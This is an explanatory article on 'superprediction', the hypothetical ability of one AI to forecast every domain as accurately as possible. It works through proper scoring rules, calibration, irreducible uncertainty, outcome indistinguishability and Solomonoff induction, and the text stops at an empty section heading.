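# Superprediction: could one AI make the most accurate possible predictions in every domain?

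## What is superprediction?

Superprediction is the hypothetical ability of a single AI system, called a superpredictor, to predict in every domain as accurately as the available information and the underlying randomness allow. A domain is a class of questions with its own regularities, such as the weather, elections or the shapes of folded proteins. The best weather models and the best protein models are currently separate programs, and neither can predict elections.

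The word comes from *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?*, posted on 4 July 2022 by a writer who goes by DragonGod on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. The post is mainly about AI takeoff, the hypothetical passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. DragonGod asks how much extra capability each further investment in intelligence would produce, and uses superprediction as an extreme case to test two models of general intelligence. DragonGod judges superprediction feasible and economically rewarding if some single algorithm works efficiently across all real-world domains (the compact hypothesis), but infeasible if general intelligence works only by selecting, generating and combining many narrow algorithms (the ensemble hypothesis).

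### The parts of the definition

DragonGod describes an AI that can make "accurate predictions in every domain" and adds, in brackets, "maximally accurate ones given available information and underlying entropy". This one-sentence definition comes from a post DragonGod labels "exploratory and unconfident", so some looseness is to be expected.

"Superprediction" could have a weaker or a stronger meaning. A system that predicted slightly better than every human expert in every field would arguably meet the weaker one. The stronger one requires predictions as accurate as possible in every field. It is more interesting because it is at least an attempt to specify a definite standard, so the word is best reserved for it.

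Superprediction requires one AI to make the most accurate possible predictions in every domain, but that AI can have any internal design. A thousand specialist programs behind a single interface would qualify if together they met this standard.

Superprediction requires the most accurate possible predictions in every domain, so strength in one domain can't make up for weakness in another. A system that forecast the weather as accurately as possible, but bond yields slightly less accurately than possible, would fail the test however good its average. DragonGod restricts the compact hypothesis to domains that occur in the real world and excludes arbitrary ones that have no bearing on real problems. A charitable reading of "every domain" applies the same restriction here.

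The definition sets no limit on computing power. Suppose the question is whether the smaller of the two prime factors of some thousand-digit number ends in a 7. The number fully determines the answer, so a superpredictor would have to answer with certainty, however much computation it takes to find the factors. DragonGod does insist on efficiency when discussing general intelligence (random search eventually solves any finite search problem, but far less efficiently than a search that exploits the problem's structure), but the sentence on superprediction does not include this requirement. It also sets no time limit, although even a flawless forecast of Tuesday's storm is of little use if it takes until Wednesday to compute.

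The definition also assumes that a forecast doesn't affect the outcome, but some forecasts do. For example, a published prediction that a bank will fail can cause the failure by prompting depositors to withdraw their money.

That leaves "maximally accurate", "available information" and "underlying entropy". Pinning these down takes some mathematics, none of it hard.

### How to score a probability

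A forecast assigns a probability to each possible outcome of a question. For a yes/no question, one number is enough, because a forecaster who gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.7 also gives a dry day 0.3. A single outcome cannot prove a forecast wrong unless the forecast was 0 or 1. If tomorrow is dry, the forecaster who said 0.7 looks worse than one who said 0.4, but dry days should follow three in ten forecasts of 0.7. Judging forecasters therefore takes many questions and a rule that penalizes each forecast according to the outcome.

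Counting correct predictions is a poor way to score forecasts because it gives probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 the same score, and the result depends on how hard the questions were. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of predicting whether the sun will rise tomorrow, where even a 100% hit rate is unimpressive.

Penalizing a forecast by its distance from the outcome, with 1 standing for "yes" and 0 for "no", rewards exaggeration. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. A forecaster who honestly says 0.7 gets a penalty of 0.3 if it happens and 0.7 if it doesn't, which averages 0.42. A forecaster who says 1 gets no penalty 70% of the time and a penalty of 1 the other 30%, which averages only 0.30, despite claiming a certainty that nobody has.

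Squaring the distance fixes the problem. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared difference between probability and outcome, averaged over questions. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), Brier was the first to look for a scoring rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play".

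Why it cannot be played follows from a line of algebra. Let the true probability of the event be $q$ and the forecast $p$. With probability $q$ the event happens and the penalty is $(1-p)^2$; with probability $1-q$ it does not, and the penalty is $p^2$. The expected penalty is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 \;=\; p^2 - 2pq + q \;=\; (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The forecaster controls only the first term, $(p-q)^2$, which reaches its minimum of zero when $p = q$. A forecaster who knows $q$ therefore does best by reporting it honestly. The second term, $q(1-q)$, depends on the question and not on $p$, so no forecaster can reduce it.

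With $q = 0.7$, the unavoidable part is $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$, which is the best expected score anyone can have on this event. A forecast of 0.9 is overconfident by twenty points, which adds $(0.9-0.7)^2 = 0.04$, for a total of 0.25. A forecast of 0.5, which favors neither outcome, has the same expected score because it is also 0.2 away from $q$.

### Avoidable and unavoidable loss

A scoring rule is *proper* if reporting one's real probabilities gives the best expected score, provided that the forecasts do not affect the outcomes. It is *strictly* proper if every other report does worse. The Brier score is one of many proper rules. For any proper rule, Waghmare and Ziegel write the expected score of a forecast as the *entropy* of the true distribution plus the *divergence* between the forecast and the truth. Entropy is the average loss that remains for a forecaster who states the true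 probabilities. Divergence is the extra loss from stating something else, and it is never negative.

The other rule in wide use is log loss, minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A forecaster who gave the actual outcome a probability of one half loses 1 bit; one who gave it a quarter loses 2; one who gave it zero loses infinitely many. For a yes/no event the expected log loss comes to

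$$\underbrace{-q\log q-(1-q)\log(1-q)}_{\text{entropy}} \;+\; \underbrace{q\log\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}}_{\text{divergence}}.$$

The first part is Shannon entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. One can read it as average surprise: it reaches its maximum of 1 bit when $q$ is one half and shrinks to nothing as the event approaches certainty either way. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the additional surprise that a forecaster suffers by expecting $p$ in a world that runs on $q$. It is zero only when the two agree, and it grows without limit as the forecaster approaches certainty in the wrong direction. For the event with a 70% chance, the two rules give these expected losses:

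| Forecast | Brier score | of which avoidable | Log loss (bits) | of which avoidable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.88 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 1.10 | 0.22 |
| 0.99 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 2.00 | 1.12 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.09 | infinite | infinite |

On the Brier score the forecasters who say 0.5 and 0.9 tie. On log loss the one who says 0.5 wins, because log loss comes down harder on misplaced confidence. This is no quirk of the example. Different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, as Waghmare and Ziegel point out, and they conclude that the choice of rule has to suit the use. At the top the disagreement vanishes, since every strictly proper rule has its minimum in the same place, at the true probabilities. "More accurate" therefore depends on the choice of rule and "maximally accurate" does not, which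 is a point in favour of the bracketed definition. (All of this presupposes that there is such a thing as the true $q$ for a given question, which is open to dispute.)

"Underlying entropy" can now be read as the part of the expected loss that no predictor could avoid. A superpredictor is then a system with zero avoidable loss on every question in every domain. Its total loss may still be large. On fair coin tosses, for example, it would score 0.25, the same as anyone who always predicts a 50% chance of heads.

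A raw score is therefore a poor guide to how close a forecaster is to the maximum. Someone who says 0.8 about events that really have a 99% chance will average a Brier score of about 0.046. That looks excellent next to the 0.25 on the coins, but nearly four fifths of it is avoidable. Certifying a superpredictor would require knowing the entropy of the questions, which a list of forecasts and outcomes does not directly contain.

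### Calibration and accuracy

A record of forecasts makes it possible to check calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Calibration is much less than one could want from a forecaster, though it can sound like enough.

Suppose it rains in a town on half of all days. One forecaster says 50% every morning. A second checks a barometer and says 80% when the pressure is low, which is half the time, and 20% otherwise. It rains on 80% of the low-pressure days and 20% of the others, so both forecasters are perfectly calibrated. The first has a Brier score of 0.25. The second scores $0.2^2 = 0.04$ on the four days in five when the outcome he called more likely happens and $0.8^2 = 0.64$ on the fifth, which averages 0.16. He is more accurate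 because he distinguishes days when rain is likely from days when it is unlikely.

Statisticians can also decompose the Brier score using the record alone. They group the days by forecast. The score is then the sum of a *calibration* score, which measures how far the forecasts are from the actual frequencies in each group, and a *refinement* score, which measures how mixed the outcomes are within each group. Foster and Hart (2026) show in *Proper Calibeating* that every proper scoring rule can be decomposed in this way. In the town, both calibration scores are zero, and the refinement scores are 0.25 and 0.16.

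A third forecaster reads the same barometer but overreacts, saying 95% when the frequency is 80% and 5% when it is 20%. Her calibration score is $0.15^2 = 0.0225$, and her refinement score is 0.16 because she reads the same barometer, so her total is 0.1825. Although she is miscalibrated, she is much more accurate than the calibrated man who says 50% every day.

Her fault is also easy to correct. A clerk with no barometer could write down each of her forecasts, look up how often it had rained after the same forecast in the past, and forecast that frequency instead. In the long run the clerk would say 80% and 20% and score 0.16. This is the simplest version of what Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, named "calibeating": beating a forecaster by the amount of her calibration error without any knowledge of the subject. This method can't improve on the man who says 50%, because his record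 contains no information to recover.

A forecaster can guarantee good calibration in advance, so an AI described as "well calibrated" may know next to nothing. Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a procedure can generate forecasts whose calibration score tends to zero whatever the outcomes turn out to be. Foster and Hart therefore advise testing for expertise with the Brier score, and never with the calibration score alone. *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) similarly concludes that calibration cannot distinguish an expert from an uninformative procedure.

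The barometer also shows that the phrase "available information" is ambiguous, because how much error is avoidable depends on what counts as available. The man who says 50% has a Brier score of 0.25. If the barometer counts as available to him, 0.09 of that is avoidable and 0.16 is not. If he has no barometer, all 0.25 is unavoidable. Someone with satellite pictures, who could sort the days into groups with a 95% and a 5% chance of rain, would reduce the unavoidable score to 0.0475. At least at this level of description, entropy depends on what the forecaster can observe, so the definition's two qualifications, information and entropy, are really the same one.

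Taken literally, this makes superprediction far too easy. An AI with no data that answered 50% to every yes/no question would arguably be maximally accurate given the information available to it. A meaningful definition has to specify the information independently of what the AI happens to have, for example as everything on the public record up to yesterday, or everything that existing instruments could measure. *Irreducible uncertainty* is the uncertainty that remains after a forecaster has learned everything it can from that set of information, so the term means little until someone specifies the set, which DragonGod does not do.

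### Omniscience, superforecasting and ultraforecasting

An omniscient being would give probability 1 to whatever was going to happen and have a Brier score of zero on every question. A superpredictor would match that only where the entropy is zero. For a fair die, it would correctly give each face a probability of one in six. Scott Alexander (2026), in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, thinks it should be uncontroversial that even the best possible forecaster could not get 100% on everything, since one could always ask about quantum effects that are unpredictable in principle. Superprediction does not require knowing the future, so the objection that nobody can know it does not apply.

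Superforecasting, despite the similar name, is a human accomplishment measured against other people. A superforecaster is a person whose record on real-world forecasting questions, such as who will win an election or which countries will go to war, is among the very best. A superforecaster may still have a lot of avoidable loss and may be unable to predict protein shapes.

Alexander uses a third word, "ultraforecasting", for the possibility that AIs will become far better forecasters than the best humans. He writes that AI forecasters have lately come close to the accuracy of top humans, but they will level off at or slightly above that accuracy if humans are already near some limit on how predictable world events are. On his rough scale, the average human scores 0, professional superforecasters score about 35, and a perfect score is 100. Much of his post goes into guessing what the best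 possible forecaster would score, short of 100. A superpredictor would reach that score on questions about world events, and the corresponding score on every other kind of question.

Ultraforecasting is defined by how far an AI outperforms humans, and superprediction by whether it reaches the limit of possible accuracy. Either could occur without the other. If the best human forecasters are already close to the limit in geopolitics, a superpredictor would beat them there only slightly, which wouldn't count as ultraforecasting. If they are far below the limit, an AI could beat them by a wide margin and still have plenty of avoidable loss on wars, elections and the weather.

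## Does the available information fix one best forecast?

The score calculations above assumed a true probability $q$. A superpredictor has to be "maximally accurate" given the available information, so every question it could face needs its own $q$. If a fixed distribution generates the questions, the evidence and the answers, each body of evidence has one best forecast. But forecasters see the evidence without seeing that distribution, so two forecasters with the same evidence can disagree without either having made a mistake.

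### The best forecast when there is a true distribution

Let $X$ stand for everything a forecaster can observe before answering a yes/no question, and let $Y$ be 1 if the answer turns out to be yes and 0 if it turns out to be no. A joint distribution gives a probability to every combination of $X$ and $Y$. From it one can calculate the conditional probability

$$f^*(x) = \Pr(Y = 1 \mid X = x),$$

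which is the chance of a yes among the cases where the evidence is $x$. In the rainy town, with the barometer as the only evidence, $f^*$ is 0.8 when the pressure is low and 0.2 otherwise.

No way of turning evidence $x$ into a forecast has a better expected score than the conditional probability $f^*(x)$, on any proper scoring rule. Given $x$, the true probability is $f^*(x)$, so the expected score of a forecast $p$ splits into entropy, which $p$ does not affect, and divergence, which reaches its minimum of zero when $p = f^*(x)$. The conditional probability is therefore the best forecast for each possible $x$, and so also on average. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, state this result for the Brier score and note that it holds for every other proper rule too.

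More evidence never worsens the best achievable expected score. A forecaster who receives an extra observation $Z$ can ignore it and score exactly as before, so the best use of $Z$ cannot do worse than that. On the Brier score the improvement is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f^*(X,Z) - f^*(X))^2\big],$$

the average squared distance by which the new evidence moves the forecast. The barometer moves the forecast from 0.5 to 0.8 or 0.2, a distance of 0.3 either way, and $0.3^2 = 0.09$ is exactly the gap between the scores of 0.25 and 0.16.

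This result holds only on average. On a low-pressure day that stays dry, the man with the barometer loses 0.64 and the man without one loses only 0.25. Evidence can also make a forecaster less sure. If it moves a probability from 0.9 to 0.5, the expected loss on that question rises from 0.09 to 0.25. The result also assumes that the forecaster interprets the evidence correctly. Someone who read the barometer backwards, saying 20% when the pressure was low, would lose 0.52 on average, about twice as much as someone who never looked at it.

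### Three heads in three tosses

Interpreting the evidence is the hard part. Suppose a coin of unknown bias lands heads three times in three tosses. What is the probability that the next toss is heads?

If the coin lands heads with probability $\theta$, the answer is $\theta$, but nobody knows $\theta$. The standard approach, Bayesian inference, starts from a *prior*, the probabilities a forecaster gives to hypotheses before seeing the evidence. Here the hypotheses are the possible values of $\theta$. Three heads have probability $\theta^3$, so the forecaster multiplies the prior weight of each $\theta$ by $\theta^3$ and then averages the predictions of all the possible coins by their new weights:

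$$\Pr(\text{heads next}) = \frac{\int_0^1 \theta \cdot \theta^3\, \pi(\theta)\, d\theta}{\int_0^1 \theta^3\, \pi(\theta)\, d\theta},$$

where $\pi$ is the prior. A uniform prior treats all values of $\theta$ alike, and the formula gives $\frac{1/5}{1/4} = 0.80$. Jeffreys' prior, another common choice for a forecaster who claims to know nothing, is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\theta(1-\theta)}$, which puts more weight on heavily biased coins. It gives 0.875.

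People with different priors should give different forecasts, even if they have the same evidence and calculate correctly. Someone who is 90% sure that the coin is fair, and thinks it has two heads if it isn't, should say 0.74. Someone who is certain that it is fair should say 0.5, even after a thousand heads.

If the coin had come from a bag in which every bias was equally common, the uniform prior would accurately describe the bag. Among coins from that bag that began with three heads, 80% would land heads on the fourth toss, so 0.80 would be the conditional probability that is optimal under the theorem. But with only one coin and no bag, there is no set of biases for the prior to describe.

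More tosses bring the forecasts together. After 300 heads in 300 tosses, the uniform prior gives heads a probability of 0.997 and Jeffreys' prior gives 0.998. But their probabilities for tails, 1 in 302 and 1 in 602, still differ by a factor of about two. If the next toss is tails, the first forecast loses 8.2 bits and the second 9.2. Most questions of interest, such as who will win the next election, don't have 300 comparable past cases to learn from.

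"Maximally accurate" means little if a forecast only has to be the best one given the forecaster's own beliefs. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, stress that "Bayes optimal", the usual technical term for the best prediction, refers to the loss a forecaster *expects* under her own beliefs and implies nothing about how well those beliefs match reality. Under log loss, the optimal report is whatever she believes, so every honest forecaster would be maximally accurate by that standard. A universal prior, such as the one Ray Solomonoff built from computer programs, would at least make the choice of starting beliefs less personal.

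### Events that happen once

Unlike coin tosses, many events can't be repeated. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) collects examples of probabilities given to such events. Barack Obama described the chance that Osama bin Laden was in the compound American troops raided in 2011 as "a 55/45 situation". Angelina Jolie wrote that her doctors put her risk of breast cancer at 87%. Bin Laden was either in the compound or not, and no one could repeat the raid to count how often he was there.

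An insurer can estimate the probability that Alice will die within a year by looking up how many similar people did, but the estimate depends on which similarities the insurer uses. Suppose 2% of 65-year-old women with high blood pressure die within a year, and 1% of 65-year-old women who swim every day. Alice belongs to both groups. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*, and Roth and colleagues cite Alan Hájek's 2007 work on it. Alice's weight, job, marital status and vaccinations each place her in other groups with different death rates, and the records don't identify any one group as the right one.

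Because more evidence never hurts, the theorem seems to recommend conditioning on everything known about Alice. But the only person who matches Alice in every recorded respect is Alice herself, and she has not died yet, so there is no frequency from which to estimate the conditional probability, even if that probability exists. Any actual number relies on an assumption about which differences between people matter, and that assumption plays the same role as the prior on the coin.

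Dawid also starts with a probability for each individual, rather than deriving Alice's from a group, and asks what those probabilities imply about groups. If a forecaster gives a thousand people an average risk of 2%, about twenty should die, so sixty deaths would be evidence against the forecasts. With enough checks of this kind, the probabilities become essentially unique. In 1985 Dawid proved that if two computable forecasters are both calibrated on every subset of cases that a program could pick out, their forecasts must converge in the long run. Roth and colleagues point out that the forecasts may still differ substantially on any finite set of data. Dawid concludes that individual risks are relative to a specified body of information and typically not computable, though he thinks they can still be useful in practice.

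### What counts as irreducible

The "underlying entropy" in DragonGod's definition is no better defined. Machine-learning researchers divide uncertainty into *aleatoric*, which comes from chance, and *epistemic*, which comes from ignorance. The usual view is that learning more reduces only the epistemic kind. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with a coin toss and the question of whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may give each answer 50%, just as for the coin, but a dictionary would settle the question.

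They also show that a new measurement can move the line between chance and ignorance, as the barometer did. Two classes of objects may overlap on one measurement, so that uncertainty about an object's class looks like chance. If a second measurement separates the classes completely, the same uncertainty becomes ignorance. But a model with more measurements is harder to fit and needs more data. Alice's insurer faces the same trade-off, because each extra detail about her leaves less to chance but also shrinks the group he can learn from. Hüllermeier and Waegeman conclude that what counts as chance or ignorance depends on the setting, including which measurements and kinds of model the forecaster allows.

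Researchers do not even agree on which parts of the setting to hold fixed. Suppose a program can draw only straight lines and the data follow a curve. No amount of data will remove the program's error. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) report in *Position* that one school counts this error as irreducible because the best straight line still has it, while another does not, because a program that drew curves would avoid it. Only the second view makes sense for superprediction, because under the first, a program limited to straight lines would count as maximally accurate once it found the best line, even though a program that drew curves could predict better.

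A simple construction in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) shows that what counts as "irreducible" also depends on where the data come from. It can be pictured as two rooms. The front room has a fair coin, and the back room has a coin with either two heads or two tails, each equally likely. All the recorded tosses took place in the front room, but the forecast is for the next toss in the back room. The best forecast is 50%, with an expected loss of 1 bit. Seeing one toss in the back room would reduce that loss to zero, while a million more tosses in the front room would not change it.

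This uncertainty is ignorance, since the back-room coin involves no chance, yet no amount of the usual data reduces it. Young therefore divides uncertainty into chance, ignorance that more of the same data removes, and ignorance that only data from a different source removes. Even a small share of data from the other source eventually helps, but the number of observations needed is inversely proportional to that share. If one toss in a thousand took place in the back room, a forecaster would need about a thousand tosses to learn much.

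A superpredictor may therefore forecast 50% if "available information" means only the existing record, but not if it also includes what anyone could learn by walking next door. An AI that can run experiments has different limits from one that can only read, even if both start with the same texts.

In another of Young's examples, the label changes but the forecast doesn't. Two fair coins are tossed out of sight, and a sensor reports whether they match. Before the report, a forecaster could learn nothing about the second coin by seeing the first, so her uncertainty about the second counts as chance. Once she has the report, seeing the first coin would reveal the second, so the same uncertainty counts as ignorance, even though her forecast for the second coin is still 50%.

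An AI's behavior is a poor guide to which kind of uncertainty it has left. Engineers often train several copies of a network and treat disagreement among them as a measure of ignorance. Young did this with eight small networks on a version of the two-room problem in which the back-room coin follows its hidden setting only 90% of the time. The true ignorance was 0.53 bits throughout, but the measured disagreement fell from 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 bits at the end, because every copy had learned to predict 50%. That forecast is also perfectly calibrated, so a calibration check would not have revealed the ignorance either.

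Bickford Smith and colleagues accept this relativity. They define reducible uncertainty as the average amount by which a forecaster's expected loss would fall if data kept arriving forever, and irreducible uncertainty as the expected loss that would remain. Both amounts depend on the loss function, the method that turns data into predictions, and the policy that decides which data to gather, so all three must be specified. Since nobody has infinite data, they suggest that practitioners focus less on this split and more on how much a realistic amount of new data would help. That is sensible advice for an engineer, but superprediction is a claim about the infinite-data limit.

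### Four ways to repair the definition

There are at least four ways to make "maximally accurate" definite. They set different goals, and a system could meet one and fail another.

The most literal repair compares forecasts with objective chances. On this view, outcomes have real probabilities, and a superpredictor reports those probabilities conditional on the available information. This keeps all the attractions of the original definition, including the theorem, but it requires believing in chances that no one can check. Roth and colleagues compare two worlds. In one, every day has a 50% chance of rain. In the other, God chose the rainy days at random before the start of time, so each day's chance is either 0 or 1. No record of dates and rainfall could distinguish these worlds. Yet a forecaster who said 50% every day would be perfect in the first world and, measured against each day's own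 chance, would have a Brier score 0.25 worse than perfect in the second.

Such a forecaster is also hard to certify for a more general reason. Sandroni proved in 2003, as Roth and colleagues recount, that if a test of forecasts against outcomes is guaranteed to pass anyone who knows the true probabilities, an algorithm with no information about them can pass it too. This extends the earlier point about calibration to every test of a single forecaster. The result does not apply to tests that compare two forecasters, because if only one of them knows the true probabilities, a suitable comparison can distinguish them.

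Alternatively, one can state a prior and call a forecast maximally accurate if it follows from that prior and the evidence. This gives exactly one right answer without assuming objective chances. Under the uniform prior, for example, the probability of another head after three heads is 0.80, so a forecast of 0.875 is a mistake. But a forecast can meet this standard and still be bad. If a system's prior gives probability 1 to the coin being fair, the system meets the standard by forecasting 50% even after a thousand heads. Calling a system a "superpredictor" would therefore always require naming the prior, and one would need a separate argument that the prior is a good one.

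Both repairs need a distribution. One can do without by asking only that the system predict nearly as well as every rival in a stated class. For log loss there is a simple way to achieve this. Take $N$ rival forecasters and give them equal weights. Forecast the weighted average of their probabilities, and after each outcome multiply each rival's weight by the probability she gave to what happened. The probability that this mixture gives to the whole record of outcomes is the average of the probabilities the $N$ rivals gave it, so it is at least $1/N$ times that of the best rival. Taking logarithms,

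$$\text{total loss of the mixture} \;\le\; \text{total loss of the best rival} + \log_2 N.$$

With 1,024 rivals, the mixture's total loss over the entire record is at most 10 bits more than that of the best rival. Over 10,000 questions, that averages at most a thousandth of a bit per question. This bound holds for any sequence of outcomes, even one chosen to make the mixture do badly.

This result is strong, but it compares the mixture only with its rivals, not with the best possible forecast. If none of the 1,024 rivals uses barometer readings, the mixture may do no better than a constant forecast of 50%. Hüllermeier and Waegeman distinguish the best predictor within a class from the best predictor overall, and the inequality does not reduce the gap between them. A larger class can narrow that gap, and $\log_2 N$ grows slowly, but the mixture requires running every rival.

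### Passing every test

The fourth repair comes from computer science. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) proposes that a predictor should produce outcomes that nobody can tell apart from nature's, rather than match nature's probabilities.

The test works as follows. Pick a case $i$ at random, such as a patient with a medical file. Then attach an outcome, either the real one, $o_i^*$, or a simulated one, $\tilde{o}_i$, drawn with the probability that the predictor gives for that patient. A tester $A$ looks at the file and the outcome and answers 1 or 0. The predictor passes if $A$ answers 1 almost equally often in both situations:

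$$\big|\Pr[A(i, o_i^*) = 1] - \Pr[A(i, \tilde{o}_i) = 1]\big| \le \varepsilon.$$

It is *outcome indistinguishable* if it passes for every tester in a stated collection.

The man who says 50% every morning passes if the tester sees only whether it rained, because it rains on half of all days. A tester that also sees the barometer can answer 1 whenever the pressure is low and it rains. This happens on 40% of real days but on only 25% of simulated ones, so the man fails for any tolerance $\varepsilon$ below 0.15. Which forecasts pass therefore depends on the choice of testers, just as the best forecast depended earlier on the prior and the class of rivals.

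Dwork and colleagues consider four degrees of access that a tester might have to a predictor, using the example of a medical board auditing a program that predicts five-year survival. They also bound how large a predictor needs to be to pass the tests, however complicated nature is. In the table, $s$ is the size of each tester as a computing circuit, $q$ is the number of times a tester may query the predictor, and $d$ is the number of bits in a patient's file.

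| What the board sees | Size of a predictor that can pass |
|---|---|
| Files and outcomes | about $s/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Also the prediction for each file | about $s/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Also predictions for any patient the board invents | $s \cdot q^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$ |
| Also the program's code | $d^{\,2^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}}$ |

When the tolerance $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, $1/\varepsilon^2$ is 100. In the top two rows, this makes the predictor about 100 times larger, which is manageable. In the third row, the 100 appears in the exponent, and in the last row it appears in the exponent of an exponent.

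The second row is closely related to *multicalibration*, which requires a forecaster to be calibrated within each of many stated groups as well as overall. This fixes much of what was wrong with calibration as a test of expertise. The man who says 50% is calibrated over the year but not on low-pressure days, so he fails if those days are one of the groups.

The large amounts of computing power needed in the lower rows are probably unavoidable. Dwork and colleagues prove, under a standard assumption about how hard it is to count certain patterns in networks, that a predictor sometimes needs far more computing power than any of its testers. The proof uses a sequence of problems, each harder than the one before. A tester that could never solve a hard problem can still check the predictor's answer to it by combining the predictor's answers to several easier ones. Each tester does only a little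 work, but the predictor has to answer every problem in the sequence correctly.

A predictor can pass these tests and still be wrong. Suppose half of all patients have a chance of 1 and the rest a chance of 0, but no feasible computation can tell from the files which are which. A predictor that assigns everyone 50% will pass every feasible test, although it is 50 points from the true probability for every patient. That may be the best available forecast for practical purposes. But superprediction has no limit on computing power, so if the files determine the outcomes, a superpredictor would have to assign each patient 0 or 1. This repair therefore replaces the original goal with one that an auditor can check.

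### When two good forecasters disagree

All four repairs leave some room for dispute, whether about the chances, the prior, the class of rivals or the choice of tests. Two forecasters with equally good records may therefore disagree about Alice. But Roth and colleagues show that, given enough data, they cannot disagree about many people without having a way to settle it.

Go back to the town and add a woman who watches the wind. She says 80% when it blows from the west and 20% when it blows from the east. Suppose that on rainy days the barometer and the wind each point to rain 80% of the time, independently of each other, and on dry days 20% of the time. She and the man with the barometer then both score 0.16, and both are perfectly calibrated, but on about a third of all days their forecasts are far apart:

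| Pressure and wind | Share of days | Barometer forecast | Wind forecast | How often it rains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, west | 34% | 80% | 80% | 94% |
| Low, east | 16% | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| High, west | 16% | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| High, east | 34% | 20% | 20% | 6% |

The procedure collects the days on which the forecasts differ by more than some margin $\varepsilon$ and sorts them by which forecaster gave the higher number. On days with low pressure and an east wind, he said 80% and she said 20%, and they cannot both be right about how often it rains on such days. In the record, it rained on 50% of those days, so both are wrong by 30 points. Each forecaster corrects their forecast for those days by their average error. In general, if a correction of size $\Delta$ applies to a share $\mu$ of cases, the Brier score falls by exactly $\mu\Delta^2$, which here is $0.16 \times 0.09 = 0.0144$.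 After the same correction on days with high pressure and a west wind, the two forecasters agree everywhere, and each one's score has fallen from 0.16 to 0.131.

This works for any two models, because a big disagreement always means that at least one of them has an error that can be corrected. If their forecasts differ by more than $\varepsilon$ on at least a share $\alpha$ of cases, then one model gives the higher forecast on at least half of those cases. On that half, their average forecasts are at least $\varepsilon$ apart, so at least one average is off from the average outcome by $\varepsilon/2$ or more. Correcting it lowers that model's Brier score by at least $\alpha\varepsilon^2/8$ (or $\alpha\varepsilon^2/16$, with the rounding that Roth and colleagues use). A Brier score cannot fall below zero, so the corrections must end, which happens only when the models differ by more than $\varepsilon$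 on less than a share $\alpha$ of cases.

The forecasters in the town now agree, but not on the best forecast. On days with low pressure and a west wind, both still say 80%, although it rains on 94% of them. They never disagreed about those days, so the procedure never corrected those forecasts. Someone who used both instruments properly would score 0.118. Roth and colleagues say explicitly that their procedure guarantees agreement, not truth, though every correction moves the forecasts closer to the truth. This suggests a test that can disqualify a supposed superpredictor. If a rival disagrees with it on many cases, and the record forces it to make a correction, then it was not a superpredictor. Agreement with every existing rival would be much weaker evidence that it was one.

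The procedure also needs fresh cases from the same source. To guarantee that two arbitrary models end up within 10 points of each other on about 90% of cases, it needs on the order of $1/(\alpha^3\varepsilon^2)$ cases, with $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. That is 800,000 before constants and logarithmic factors, although an easy example like the town needs far fewer. The number does not depend on how complicated the models are. A life insurer or a weather service could find that many cases, but there are far too few presidential elections, so two forecasters who disagree about the next one may both have excellent records and no way to settle who is closer to the truth.

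## Can one algorithm learn to predict everything?

A mixture of forecasters is only guaranteed to do about as well as its best member, so one way to strengthen the guarantee is to add members. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described a mixture of every forecaster that a computer could run. This method, now called Solomonoff induction, learns any pattern that a program can produce, and it is probably the closest thing mathematics has to a superpredictor. But no computer can carry it out, and no computable substitute can do everything it does.

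### Programs as hypotheses

Solomonoff reduced all prediction to the task of predicting the next bit in a string of 0s and 1s. The string can encode a record of events on any subject. The predictor gives a probability for each bit in turn before seeing it. Every program that prints bits is a hypothesis about where the string comes from, and the predictor keeps that hypothesis as long as the program's output matches the bits seen so far.

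There are infinitely many programs, so they can't all have the same weight. In Solomonoff's scheme, a program that is $L$ bits long has weight $2^{-L}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. This is the probability of producing the program by tossing a coin for each bit. A given ten-bit program, for example, would come up about once in 1,024 attempts. As long as no program is the beginning of another, the weights add up to at most 1.

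Let $x$ be the record so far. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, write Solomonoff's probability for $x$ as

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x} 2^{-|p|},$$

where $U$ is the computer that runs the programs and $|p|$ is the length of program $p$. The forecast that the next bit is a 1 is $M(x1)/M(x)$, which is the share of the surviving weight that belongs to programs that print a 1 next.

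Suppose the record is 0101 and only three programs match it. A 10-bit program repeats 01 forever, a 13-bit program repeats 01011 forever, and a 14-bit program prints 0101 followed by endless 0s. Their weights are in the ratio 16 to 2 to 1. Only the 13-bit program prints a 1 next, so the probability of a 1 is 2/19, or about 11%. If the next bit is a 0, the 13-bit program drops out, and the probability that the following bit is a 1 becomes 16/17, or about 94%. This is ordinary Bayesian updating with a prior set by program length.

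These three programs involve no randomness, but others do. For example, a program could use random input to simulate a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The mixture therefore includes every probability distribution that a program can compute.

### The guarantee

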